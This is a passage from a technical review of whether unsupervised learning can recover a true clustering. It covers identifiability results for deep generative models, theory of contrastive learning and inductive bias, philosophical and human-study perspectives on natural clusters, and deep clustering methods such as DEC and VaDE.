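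The theorem also covers distributions that rotation would change, such as uniform ones, which fill a square rather than a round cloud. One can stretch each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases of two kinds. The method must favor particular solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. They do not consider the task hopeless, because their theorem allows arbitrary generative models and real data may have more structure. The rival factors in the theorem also need not be useful. Hardly anyone would want to sort digits by the sum of width and slant, so most of these factors are more like Goodman's "grue" than like a second valid facet.

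The paper also reports an experiment in which the researchers trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods, six settings per method, 50 random starts and seven datasets. The disentanglement scores depended more on the random start and the setting than on the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

### Priors with several clouds

Rotating a single round cloud can't be detected because the cloud looks the same from every direction. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) studied priors that are mixtures of Gaussian clouds. They also assumed that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it applies a linear map and a shift within each of several regions. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, have this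 form.

Under these assumptions and a mild condition on the decoder, the distribution of the data determines the mixture up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If the decoder is also continuous and never maps two different codes to the same output, the data determine the decoder up to the same map. No stronger result is possible without further assumptions, because one can always stretch or rotate the codes and change the decoder to undo this. When the codes form a single standard Gaussian cloud, only the rotation in the example above remains undetermined.

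Two models of this kind that fit the data exactly can still differ by an affine map. This map can stretch, tilt and shift the clouds but cannot move an item from one cloud to another, so the models agree on the clusters.

Identifying the individual axes requires further assumptions. For example, the coordinates could be independent within each cloud, with one cloud round and the other twice as wide as the first in one direction and three times as wide in the other. The coordinates are then uncorrelated in both clouds only along these two directions, so the data determine the axes up to their order, scale and origin. If the second cloud were also round, any rotation of the axes would fit the data equally well.

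Kivva and colleagues also consider several hidden categories, which is close to the idea of facets. Four latent clouds (red cubes, red balls, blue cubes and blue balls) could come from one category with four values or from two categories with two values each. They prove that the second description can be recovered, including the number of categories and their values, under some extra conditions. One is that each category affects at least one coordinate of the code that the other does not. Another is to choose the description with the most categories, because two categories can always be merged into one without changing the data. A model of this kind would return both colour and shape, and the user would choose between them.

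The results don't hold without these assumptions. If the decoder can be any function, it can make any mixture of clouds produce the same output as any other mixture. Even with a piecewise affine decoder, the results can fail if the decoder folds, sending different inputs to the same output. For example, three equally common clouds of the same width could be centred at −2, −1 and 3, with a decoder that outputs the absolute value. Moving the middle cloud from −1 to 1 leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, but no affine map turns the first set of centres into the second.

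A larger difficulty is that the proofs compare models that match the data distribution exactly. Kivva and colleagues point out that a single Gaussian cloud with a complex enough decoder can approximate any distribution, so on a finite sample, a model with one cloud may fit about as well as a model with four. They prefer the model with four because its decoder is simpler and probably easier to learn. That preference is reasonable, but it is an inductive bias. Their results also concern the exact likelihood, whereas VAEs are normally trained on an approximation to it.

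Their experiments mainly concern stability. In 50 small simulated models, the true parameters always had the highest likelihood. When they trained the multi-facet network of Falck and colleagues on MNIST ten times from different starts, the learned codes had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.94 between runs, depending on the version of the score and the type of unit. This similarity shows that the method has a consistent bias, but that bias could still favour a facet the user doesn't want.

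In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) relaxes some earlier conditions by allowing decoders that jump or fold, provided that the codes and the data have the same number of dimensions. To recover the mixture, Wu assumes that the data contain a boundary where exactly one piece of the decoder starts or stops contributing. The absolute value function does not meet this condition because both of its pieces start at zero. Recovering the decoder as well requires, among other things, that no affine map other than the identity sends the mixture onto itself. Two identical round clusters of equal weight violate this condition because a half turn about their midpoint swaps them.

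*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) considers binary data and a freely learned prior. As the number of observed variables grows, the data determine the decoder only up to a rotation, which is the same ambiguity as in the width and slant example. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) shows that the conditions for identifiability can be hard to meet in applied work. Its model groups patients by the course of their health over time. The identifiability proof requires a decoder that never gives two codes the same output, but the architecture used in the paper does not guarantee this.

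### Contrastive learning and the positive-pair graph

Contrastive learning relies on augmentations instead of a prior. Two augmented versions of the same item form a positive pair, and training gives them similar representations while pushing the representations of different items apart. In the corresponding graph, every possible augmented image is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that they form a positive pair. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) traces this graph to HaoChen and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, for a suitable loss and a sufficiently flexible network, contrastive learning amounts to spectral clustering of the graph. Spectral clustering finds functions that vary across the whole graph but hardly change along its edges, so they are nearly constant within each well-connected group.

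The augmentations can determine which facet the network finds. If an augmentation repaints toy blocks red or blue at random, positive pairs link red cubes with blue cubes but never link a cube with a ball. The graph then has two separate parts, cubes and balls, and can no longer be divided by colour without cutting edges. If an augmentation only dims the light a little, and the blocks differ enough in other ways, the pictures of each block stay separate from those of every other block. The graph then has eight parts, one for each block, and any grouping of whole blocks cuts no edges, which leaves the same freedom as in the mutual information example.

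Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, present evidence that ordinary practice is close to the second case. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images an augmentation came from. Across the ten classes, the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time on new augmentations of those images, so augmentations of different images rarely overlap.

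They also studied the case where augmented versions of different images never overlap, the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of images, and half of the images belong to each of two classes. They proved that for any representation, there is another with a contrastive loss at least as low from which a linear classifier can do little better than guess the class. The proof works by shuffling which image receives which representation. A low loss only requires that versions of the same image stay together and different images stay apart, and shuffling preserves both. Therefore, a guarantee that depends only on the augmentations and the value of the loss cannot explain why contrastive learning works in this setting.

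A simulation illustrates the gap between a representation's loss and its usefulness. Each item is a list of 1s and −1s. The class depends on a few of these values, and the augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
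| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the worst loss in the table but the best accuracy of the trained models. A function that takes the sign of every value makes the useless solution possible because, unlike a linear function, it can undo the shrinking and identify the original item exactly.

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that augmentations of different images never overlapped. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet, but their representations were nearly useless for recognising the objects. The ResNet ignored the added pixels, and its representations worked well for this task. With the full set of standard augmentations and no added pixels, all three architectures behaved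 similarly, so architecture mattered most when the augmentations did little to constrain the representations.

### Clusters that an architecture can implement

HaoChen and Ma (2022) turned this observation into a general theory in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They say a function implements a cluster if it outputs 1 on every item in the cluster and 0 on every other item. The graph may contain many clusters, but the representation can only reflect those the architecture can implement.

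Their definition of "minimal implementable clusters" has three parts. Take a partition of the augmented data into m sets.

- A positive pair falls into two different sets with probability less than α.
- The architecture can implement all m sets.
- The architecture cannot split any of the sets cleanly.

To make the last part precise, HaoChen and Ma take any number g(x) that a linear readout can compute from the network's output, and define for each set S

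Q(g) = E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / E[(g(x) − g(x′))²].

The numerator of Q averages over positive pairs (x, x⁺) within S, and the denominator averages over independently drawn x and x′ from S. If g takes one value on half of S and another on the other half, and no positive pair links the halves, then g splits S perfectly and Q is zero. The definition requires Q to be at least β for every g that the architecture allows. A set may therefore contain well-separated groups, as long as the architecture allows no g that distinguishes them.

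Suppose now that the user's labels are constant on each of the m sets and that the representation has exactly m dimensions. If training finds the lowest possible loss, and its penalty for badly scaled representations is strong enough, then some linear classifier on the representation has a squared error of at most

(α/β) × P_max / (P_min − α),

where P_max and P_min are the shares of the data in the largest and smallest sets. For sets of equal size and small α, this is roughly α/β. With ten equal sets, α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the bound is 0.05 × 0.1/0.09, or about 0.056. The bound applies only to labels that follow the implementable sets. If the sets are shapes, it promises nothing to someone who wants colours.

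### The hypercube example

HaoChen and Ma's main example is a variant of the simulation by Saunshi and colleagues. Each item is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The augmentation leaves the first s values unchanged and multiplies each of the others by a separate random number between 1/2 and 1. The user wants to sort the items by the sign of one of the first s values.

When d = 2 and s = 1, the items are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and the augmentation slides each corner up or down along a short vertical segment. No positive pair links two segments, so the graph has four separate parts. These can be divided into two groups of two in three ways: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other.

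1. A linear representation has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Positive pairs differ only in x₂, so they match exactly only if w₂ = 0. The loss also fixes the average squared output at 1, which leaves x₁ or −x₁. The linear model therefore finds the left/right grouping.
2. An unrestricted function can also output the sign of x₂. This is constant on each segment and has an average square of 1, so its loss is just as low. It gives the top/bottom grouping.
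3. The product of x₁ and the sign of x₂ has the same loss again, and it gives the diagonal grouping.

The second and third solutions are useless to someone who wants the left/right grouping. The best linear prediction of x₁ from either one is zero everywhere, which gives a squared error of 1.

A linear model with s output dimensions always permits a perfect classifier in this example. An unrestricted model with 2ᵈ⁻¹ dimensions or fewer has solutions with the lowest possible loss but an error of at least 1. For d = 20 and s = 5, five dimensions are enough for the linear model, while the unrestricted model can fail with as many as 524,288. The theorem shows that such failures exist among the lowest-loss solutions, but not that training would find them. HaoChen and Ma had to extend their theory to obtain the figure of s dimensions, because the version based on minimal implementable clusters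 counts every combination of the first s values separately and therefore requires 2ˢ dimensions.

The linear model succeeds because its limits happen to suit the task. A linear classifier on a linear representation could not produce a grouping that depends on the product of two of the preserved values. HaoChen and Ma prove a similar result for arbitrary groupings based on the first s values with a one-layer ReLU network, which needs 2ˢ dimensions.

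When s is larger than 1, the architecture also leaves the choice of facet open. With d = s = 2, the augmentation changes nothing, and a linear function can express the left/right and top/bottom groupings but not the diagonal one. The learned representation is the original square, possibly rotated or reflected, so it preserves both of these groupings. Two-cluster k-means on that representation scores them equally, as it did for the standardised parcels. The theorem avoids this tie by assuming that someone later trains a classifier with labels that specify the facet.

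### The check on CIFAR-10

HaoChen and Ma tested whether real architectures limit clusters in this way by training four networks on CIFAR-10 and measuring how well each could divide the test images into m groups. For each m, they trained the network with m outputs, rescaled the outputs to be uncorrelated and equally large, and computed the average squared difference between the outputs for positive pairs. They repeated this for nine strengths of the scaling penalty and kept the lowest average.

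| Number of groups (m) | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.224 |
| 300 | 0.459 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.521 |

HaoChen and Ma call the score a cut value and describe it as the fraction of edges that run between clusters. With their scaling, it is twice that fraction if every image belongs fully to one of m equal clusters. ResNet-101's scores of 0.053 and 0.459 would then mean that about 3% of positive pairs cross between clusters when m = 10, and about 23% when m = 300.

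The low scores at m = 10 are good evidence that these networks can form ten groups that augmentations rarely cross. The scores do not show which groups these are, because the calculation uses no labels. Groups based on the background would score as well as groups based on the object if augmentations crossed both equally rarely.

The high scores at m = 300 are weaker evidence that the networks cannot form finer clusters. HaoChen and Ma call the test a "crude surrogate" for that assumption because it does not measure β or try to split any particular cluster. The score should also rise somewhat with m for any architecture, because it is an average over m outputs, and dropping the worst of 300 outputs leaves 299 whose average is no higher. The size of the increase is more informative, but the Wide ResNet's score rises only from 0.080 to 0.093 between m = 10 and m = 30, which gives little reason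 to think that the network cannot form more than ten clusters.

A high score may also reflect the solution reached in training rather than what the architecture allows. The ResNet-18 that Saunshi and colleagues trained could tell apart 5,000 images of the same class almost perfectly. A network that can do this could also sort them into 300 arbitrary groups with very few crossings, at least for images it had seen in training.

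### Connected classes and the scale of augmentation

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) returns to the graph to study how much overlap a theory needs. Two images of the same class need not share an augmentation, provided that a chain of overlapping images connects them. For example, a very thin 3 and a very bold 3 might share no augmented version, but a series of 3s with slightly different widths could link them. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) makes a similar assumption for each cluster and shows how pulling neighbouring images together can then bring the whole cluster together. Both theories start from given classes and assume that the augmentations connect the images within each class. They explain how contrastive learning can recover a grouping that the augmentations already favour. It is uncertain how often their assumption holds, because Saunshi and colleagues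 measured almost no overlap.

Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, study data that form one connected surface with no gaps between groups, such as images of dog breeds, which may have no sharp boundaries between them. The augmentation adds a little Gaussian noise to each point. They prove that as the number of points grows, and the radius within which points are linked shrinks slowly enough, the functions that spectral clustering finds on the augmentation graph approach smooth functions determined by the shape of the surface and the density of the data. A network of bounded size can approximate smooth functions, so their result removes the need to assume, as the 2021 theory did, that some network reaches the lowest loss.

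The result depends on how the noise scale and the edge-weight scale compare with that radius. In a simulation, Li and Neuman drew 4,000 points from a dumbbell-shaped surface, which divides naturally into two groups at its bottleneck. When the noise scale was much smaller than the edge-weight scale, as their theory recommends, the first informative function on the graph located the bottleneck. When both scales equaled the radius, the function did not locate it on the same surface.

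## Arguments and human studies on whether one clustering is the true one

A dumbbell-shaped surface has an obvious bottleneck, and most people would say that a method that misses it is wrong. That judgment assumes that the two halves are separate groups whether or not anyone wants to separate them. Realists about clusters hold that at least some groups exist in this way. Their critics reply that we can only judge a clustering by how well it serves its purpose.

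### Natural kinds, mixtures and dense regions

Van Mechelen and colleagues illustrate the realist aim with a passage from Plato, in which Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are". Philosophers call the resulting groups natural kinds. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) describes these as classes that are separate in reality, independently of any observer, with chemical elements and biological species as the usual candidates. Philosophers disagree about whether members of a kind must share certain properties, obey the same laws or meet some other condition. Nelson Goodman rejected the word "natural" for kinds altogether. Ian Hacking tied kinds to human activity and usefulness, which allows more than one system of kinds.

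Statisticians make the idea precise by assuming that the data come from a probability distribution. In a mixture model, the density of the data is

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + … + πₖfₖ(x),

and each item comes from component j with probability πⱼ. An item's true cluster is the component it came from. This definition requires the mixture to be identifiable, which means that no other weights and components of the same type give the same density. Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, but mixtures of uniform distributions are not. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is an equal mixture of one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2. It is also a mixture of one from 0 to 0.5, with a weight of 1/4, and one from 0.5 to 2, with a weight of 3/4. Hennig suspects that statisticians choose identifiable families for technical reasons, and not because such families are especially good models of real groups.

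Other definitions use only the density. Under one, a true cluster is all the points from which the steepest way up leads to the same density peak. Under another, it is a connected region where the density exceeds a chosen cut-off.

These definitions can conflict even when the data come from only two bell curves. Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 1 and supplies half of the items.

| Definition of a cluster | Centres 1.5 apart | Centres 3 apart |
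|---|---|---|
| Component of the mixture | 2 | 2 |
| Peak of the density | 1 | 2 |
| Region with density above 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| Region with density above 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

When the centres are 1.5 apart, the curves add up to a single hump, because a second peak appears only when the distance exceeds 2. There are still two components, but even someone who knows both curves exactly and assigns each item to the more probable one will get about 23% of the items wrong. When the centres are 3 apart, the density is 0.20 at the peaks and 0.13 in the valley between them, so a density cut-off below 0.13 gives one dense region and a cut-off between 0.13 and 0.20 gives two.

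Hennig gives a richer example, a two-dimensional distribution with five Gaussian components, four peaks (two components share a centre) and, at a suitable cut-off, three dense regions. K-means with K = 5 divides it in yet another way. Hennig concedes that this partition may look counter-intuitive, but it is the right one for somebody who wants five centres that represent the points as closely as possible.

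These definitions are also sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Few statisticians believe that real data follow a Gaussian mixture exactly, and Hennig points out that a mixture with more components and quite different clusters may very closely approximate a slightly different distribution. Counting peaks does not avoid the problem, because for any distribution there are others with many more peaks that could not be reliably distinguished from it, however much data one had. A realist can accept this and still believe that some groups are real, but must then explain which definition captures them, and the distribution does not determine the answer.

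### Judging a clustering by its use

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and how they will use it. In a 2009 draft of the paper, they illustrate this with a long dispute in biology between pheneticists, who classify organisms by their observable traits, and cladists, who classify them by descent. A score for clustering algorithms could not settle the dispute, even in principle, because the two camps disagree about what a classification should show.

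The draft distinguishes two broad uses of clustering. The first is preprocessing. A company might cluster songs so that its recommender system has less data to handle. The best clustering is then the one that leads to the best recommendations, even if the groups mean nothing or change completely when new data arrive. The second is exploration, in which an analyst looks for patterns that might suggest a hypothesis. For this use, the three researchers want the clusters to reappear in a fresh sample, because an analyst has limited time and would waste it on patterns that are only noise.

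This second use is harder for the purpose view to handle, because an analyst who is exploring has no definite purpose by which to judge the result. The draft suggests asking people to form hypotheses with the help of a clustering algorithm, then testing them on independent data. This test would also need a "placebo clustering" for comparison, and the researchers regard designing one as a major obstacle. Requiring clusters to reappear in new data also brings back part of the realist's concern, since the groups then have to belong to the population and not just to the sample.

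Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong*, argues that the purpose of a clustering matters even after the user has fixed the distance measure. Most people want clusters to keep similar items together and dissimilar items apart, but these goals conflict when the items form a long line, because neighbours are similar and the two ends are not. Ben-David gives examples of tasks that call for different ways of resolving this conflict.

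- A hospital that is looking for duplicate patient records must avoid treating two people as one. It needs small clusters with no dissimilar members.
- A botanist who wants to predict the spread of a fungus must keep neighbouring plants together, because the fungus can pass between them. The whole line is one cluster.
- A town that is drawing up school districts needs clusters of roughly similar size, even if a boundary separates close neighbours.

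Ben-David complains that theorists put much of their effort into getting closer to the minimum of a given cost function, when the choice of cost function usually affects the usefulness of the result more. He compares analysts who pick an algorithm for its popularity or speed to a doctor who prescribes a drug because colleagues like it.

### Hennig's middle position

Hennig accepts that the right clustering depends on its aim, but he thinks finding real groups is a legitimate aim. He calls an aim realist if it is to discover a meaningful structure, such as the species in a sample of beetles, and constructive if it is to divide the data for a practical reason, whether or not the groups differ in any deep way. For example, a shop may need five market segments even if its customers vary smoothly.

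The two kinds of aim often call for different methods. Hennig recommends k-means for many constructive aims because it heavily penalises large distances within clusters. He considers it unsuitable for finding species, which can vary widely in size and geographical range. He admits that the distinction between the aims is a matter of degree. A Marxist may regard social classes as real, while another sociologist uses them as a convenient way to describe inequality that has no sharp boundaries.

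Hennig asks researchers to state their "cluster concept", meaning the characteristics their clusters should have. If a database will show users one image to represent each cluster, every image should be close to the centre of its cluster. If a marketing department has to address each segment, a few variables should be enough to describe it. Such characteristics can conflict. For instance, requiring clusters of similar size may force outliers into distant clusters, which increases the distances within those clusters.

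Hennig applies the same reasoning to an example found in many papers, a ring of points around a central ball. Separating the ring from the ball is correct for someone who wants connected groups, but it puts the least similar points together, because the largest distances in the data are between points on opposite sides of the ring. K-means with K = 2 instead cuts across both shapes. Authors often present this as a failure, but they should say that they want connected groups.

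Van Mechelen and colleagues turn this advice into a framework with six parts: the user's concerns, the aims of the data analysis, the data, data preparation, the core analysis, and output processing. The user's concerns come first, and the analyst must translate them into aims that a method can meet. Grouping may not be the main concern. For example, a physician may mainly want to predict how long patients will survive, while allowing for unknown subgroups that need different prediction rules.

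The engineer who wants to check a digit reader on faint writing is an example of how the framework guides a choice. The aim is to form groups with similar stroke widths, so the engineer prepares the data by measuring the width in each image, divides the images by width, and compares the reader's error rates across the groups. Someone who began with the core analysis and ran k-means on the pixels would have no reason to expect such groups. The engineer still has to decide what to be concerned about without help from the framework.

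### Whether dependence on purpose makes clustering arbitrary

Even if a clustering is only good for some purpose, the data can show that it is bad once that purpose is fixed. Being able to invent a purpose to suit any clustering therefore doesn't make all clusterings equally good. For example, whether two depots shorten the drive to thirteen villages doesn't depend on which map their owner prefers. Hennig makes this point using the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea that reality is whatever is not subject to our will. On this view, people construct their categories but cannot make every category work.

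Several clusterings may still fit a purpose equally well, as when a user wants two compact groups and the four parcels form a square. The purpose may also be vague. Hennig has often advised researchers who realized what they wanted only after seeing a clustering that didn't suit them, such as one with clusters too small to use. Changing the method at that point is reasonable, but researchers can then easily keep trying methods until the data appear to confirm what they already believed. Van Mechelen and colleagues warn that choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one can lead to biased conclusions and overconfidence. To guard against this, Hennig recommends choosing variables because they matter to the question, explaining the choice openly, and checking the final clustering on new data.

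These safeguards open a clustering to criticism but do not make it unique. Hennig wants scientists to agree that a classification is legitimate and useful, but he does not require them to agree that it is the only one.

### Data with several independent factors

Knowing how a dataset was generated does not always determine which clustering is the true one, though a realist might argue that it does. For artificial data such as Clevr-4, we know the generating process completely. The program draws the four facets independently, and each defines a partition that follows a real cause of the differences between scenes. All four partitions are therefore real, and knowing the program gives us no basis for choosing which one to return.

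Merging the four components of the toy-block mixture by colour is as faithful to the process that generated the blocks as merging them by shape. The argument that the finest partition is the true one, because every combination of values is a separate component, therefore does not help someone who wants two clusters. It also fails for factors that vary continuously, such as stroke width, whose only finest division puts every distinct width in its own cluster.

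A better realist reply is that some factors explain more than others. Knowing that an animal is a crow tells us about its skeleton, diet, voice and eggs, whereas knowing that it is black tells us much less. This is a reason, not tied to a single narrow purpose, to prefer species to colour, and it may be why species are popular candidates for natural kinds. The argument works when one factor predicts many of the others, so it can't favour one clustering of Clevr-4 over another, because no factor in that dataset predicts any other.

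A realist can also accept that a dataset may have more than one true clustering. Hennig observes that the objects in a dataset can usually be grouped into real categories in many ways, and that a real category need not form a cluster in a particular dataset. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey so similarly that a clustering algorithm cannot separate them.

### Grouping points by eye

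Researchers often print a scatterplot to let readers see for themselves that a new algorithm has found the right groups. This is persuasive only if people see the same groups, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

Jorge Santos and Joaquim Marques de Sá ran a human clustering study in 2005 with 30 small two-dimensional datasets that they had drawn by hand, including spirals, crossing shapes and groups of different density. Santos and Embrechts describe the results in *A Family of Two-Dimensional Benchmark Data Sets*. Adults and children aged six to seven grouped the points, and the adults produced fewer different solutions for each dataset. Many of the children picked out very small groups. The adults still proposed four different solutions for a dataset called "Anchor", in which the density of points varies. Santos and Embrechts report neither the number of participants nor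 a rate of agreement, so their account supports only these broad comparisons.

They also tested whether standard formulas for choosing the number of clusters agree with people's choices. They applied four formulas to the output of two algorithms on 29 of the datasets, and the formulas matched the number people suggested in only 74 of 232 cases (32%). The formulas did better on simple, well-separated groups.

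Lewis (2009), in *Finding a Better k*, asked 18 undergraduates how many groups they saw in 50 displays of points. Each student saw every display four times, at two sizes and two rotations, and could give more than one answer. When the points came from well-separated Gaussian clouds, almost all the students gave the number of clouds. For other displays, the answers peaked at two different numbers. In interviews, 13 students said they had looked for dense areas, 11 said they had counted shapes, and nine said they had done both. The two-peaked answers came from displays on which these strategies give different numbers. For example, a student looking at two crossing shapes would count two by shape but only one connected mass of points.

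Lewis then compared the students' answers with those of two algorithms, one that follows dense regions and one that fits Gaussian distributions. A simple combination of the two came closer to the students' answers than either alone. Its total divergence was 246 (lower is closer), against 269 for the density method and 316 for the Gaussian one. This is consistent with the students' reports that they used more than one notion of a group.

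Lewis, Margareta Ackerman and Virginia de Sa later measured agreement on the quality of finished clusterings, in an experiment described in *Anthropocentric Data Analysis* (Lewis, 2011). They made nine partitions of each of 19 two-dimensional datasets, mostly by placing between two and six centres at random and assigning each point to the nearest. Twelve novices and five experts, including the three researchers, chose the two best partitions and the worst one from each set of nine. The researchers also scored the same partitions with seven mathematical measures of quality.

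The researchers reported agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Each set had two "best" ratings, one "worst" and six neutral ones, so two people choosing at random would give a partition the same rating 51% of the time. The kappa values therefore correspond to the following rates of agreement.

| Raters | Kappa | Same rating from two raters |
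|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.213 | 61% |
| Novices | 0.183 | 60% |
| Mathematical measures | 0.128 | 57% |

Lewis and his co-authors stress that people agreed more than the measures did, which they take as support for judging clusterings by eye. The comparison is fair, but all three rates are close to chance. Even the least consistent novice repeated earlier ratings far more often than chance would predict, so carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement. Some of it reflects different standards. Novices strongly preferred partitions with few clusters (a correlation of −0.73 between the number of clusters and a "best" rating), while the experts' preference was weaker (−0.43). The task may also have lowered agreement, because raters had to name two "best" partitions even when all nine were poor.

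### Sorting objects and documents

A scatterplot shows only two variables, and the experimenter chose them. Experiments with objects or documents give people more freedom to choose which facet to group by.

In the best-known free-sorting experiments, which Douglas Medin and colleagues published in 1987, people sorted items that varied in several features, each with two values. The researchers had built the items around two prototypes, so each item shared most of its features with one prototype. People still tended to sort by a single feature.

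Ten items, each described by four binary digits, can be grouped by overall resemblance or by a single digit. Two of the items, 1111 and 0000, are prototypes, and each of the other eight differs from one prototype in one digit. Grouping by overall resemblance puts 0111 with 1111, since they share three digits. Sorting by the first digit puts 0111 with 0000 instead, and 1000 with 1111. K-means would favour overall resemblance, because the total squared distance from items to their cluster means is 6.4, compared with 7.2 for sorting by the first digit. Sorting by any of the other three digits also gives 7.2, so two people who both sort by one feature can still disagree. People's preference for simple rules therefore doesn't determine which feature is the right one. That preference may also depend on the instructions, because a single feature with two values is an easy way to satisfy a request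 for two groups.

People agree even less when the items have rich meanings. Macskassy, Banerjee and colleagues (1998), in *Human Performance on Clustering Web Pages*, asked people to group pages returned by search queries and found that, on average, two people's clusterings had little in common. Individuals also varied the size, number and overlap of their clusters from one query to another. In the conference version of the study, the researchers call the results a "sobering note" for anyone seeking a single correct method for clustering web pages.

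### What agreement could prove

High agreement would show that people share a way of seeing the data, which is enough for some purposes. If the aim is to help visitors to a website find photographs, the groups most visitors expect are good groups. Agreement also makes it less likely that a grouping is one researcher's invention.

But people can agree on a grouping and still be wrong about what lies behind the data. Almost everyone who learns the night sky can see the seven stars of the Big Dipper as a group, but only five of them travel through space together, while the two at the ends move separately. Astronomers had to measure the stars' motions to find this out, because no survey of stargazers would have revealed it. Similarly, students who correctly count the clouds in a Gaussian display show that they can recover well-separated groups of that type, but not that clusters in general are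 Gaussian clouds.

Disagreement between people is also limited evidence that several clusterings are valid, since people may be confused, bored or unable to see a pattern that is there. It is stronger evidence when each answer follows a rule that people can state and apply again, as with the students who looked for dense areas and those who counted shapes. Even then, the point-cloud studies mainly concern the number of groups and the notion of a cluster. They can't show how people would choose between grouping by colour and grouping by shape, because a plot of unlabelled points doesn't offer that choice.

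## Experiments on which grouping neural networks find

A neural network's training determines whether it clusters photographs by colour, shape or something else. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Deep Clustering* that without labels, a deep clustering method must rely on prior knowledge that its designers build in, such as the assumption that each cluster forms a bell-shaped cloud or that recolouring a photograph does not change what it shows. Four influential types of method make different assumptions, so they tend to group data by different facets.

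### Reconstruction and centroids

Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015), in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, introduced Deep Embedded Clustering (DEC), which works as follows.

1. Train an encoder and a decoder, together called an autoencoder, to reproduce each image from a code of ten numbers with the lowest squared error.
2. Discard the decoder and run k-means on the ten-number codes to obtain K centres, or centroids.
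3. For each item i and cluster j, compute a probability qᵢⱼ that is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the item's code to the centre.
4. Compute a sharper target pᵢⱼ that is proportional to qᵢⱼ²/fⱼ, where fⱼ is the sum of cluster j's probabilities over all items.
5. Adjust the encoder and the centres to bring q closer to p. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 0.1% of the items change cluster.

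With two clusters of equal size, a probability of 0.6 has a target of 0.69, and 0.9 has a target of 0.99. Dividing by fⱼ stops large clusters from absorbing everything. If the cluster with probability 0.6 is twice as large as the other, its target is only 0.53. These steps mostly strengthen the grouping that k-means found in step 2. If the first clusters separated bold digits from thin ones, the same formula would sharpen that separation.

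The facet DEC finds therefore depends largely on its autoencoder, whose loss sums squared errors over pixels. Suppose a grey-scale image has 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a small object covers 100 of them. If the decoder gets the whole background wrong by 0.2, the error is 900 × 0.04 = 36. If it draws the wrong object, so that 60 pixels are wrong by 0.5, the error is only 60 × 0.25 = 15. A small code will therefore store the background first. DEC should favour attributes that change many pixels, such as background, overall colour or pose, and suppress small details even if they matter to the user. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that an autoencoder also processes each image on its own and largely ignores how images relate to one another, so its codes may not separate groups well.

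DEC's results fit this account. DEC's accuracy on MNIST was 84.3%, which was high in 2015. K-means scored 53.5% on the pixels and 81.8% on the autoencoder's codes, so most of the improvement came from the autoencoder rather than the clustering objective. Xie and colleagues also clustered STL-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, using edge directions and a coarse colour map as input. The clusters of aeroplanes, cars and trucks were mostly correct, but some clusters grouped animals by pose instead of species.

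On MNIST, DEC tended to merge the 4s and the 9s. Xie and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters and compared the loss on training and held-out images. Going from nine clusters to ten sharply worsened the held-out loss relative to the training loss, and nine clusters also gave the highest NMI. They concluded that nine was the best number, although there are ten digits.

DEC remains in use. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) applies it to short bursts of noise in the Japanese gravitational-wave detector KAGRA.

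### A mixture of clouds

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Deep Embedding*, built clustering into a variational autoencoder. Their model, VaDE, generates an image by picking a cluster from a Gaussian mixture, drawing a code from that cluster's Gaussian, and passing the code through a decoder. Training adjusts the Gaussians and the networks together to increase the usual approximation to the likelihood.

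Falck and colleagues rewrote this objective as three terms. The first rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes close to the mixture as a whole. The third matters most for the choice of facet because it penalises images that lie between clusters. The encoder gives each image a small region of possible codes rather than a single code. If half of those codes imply a 90% chance of cluster A and the other half imply 10%, the best single estimate is 50%, and a penalty of 0.51 remains. If all the codes imply 90%, the penalty is zero. Falck and colleagues corrected an earlier claim by Jiang and colleagues that this term could always be reduced to zero.

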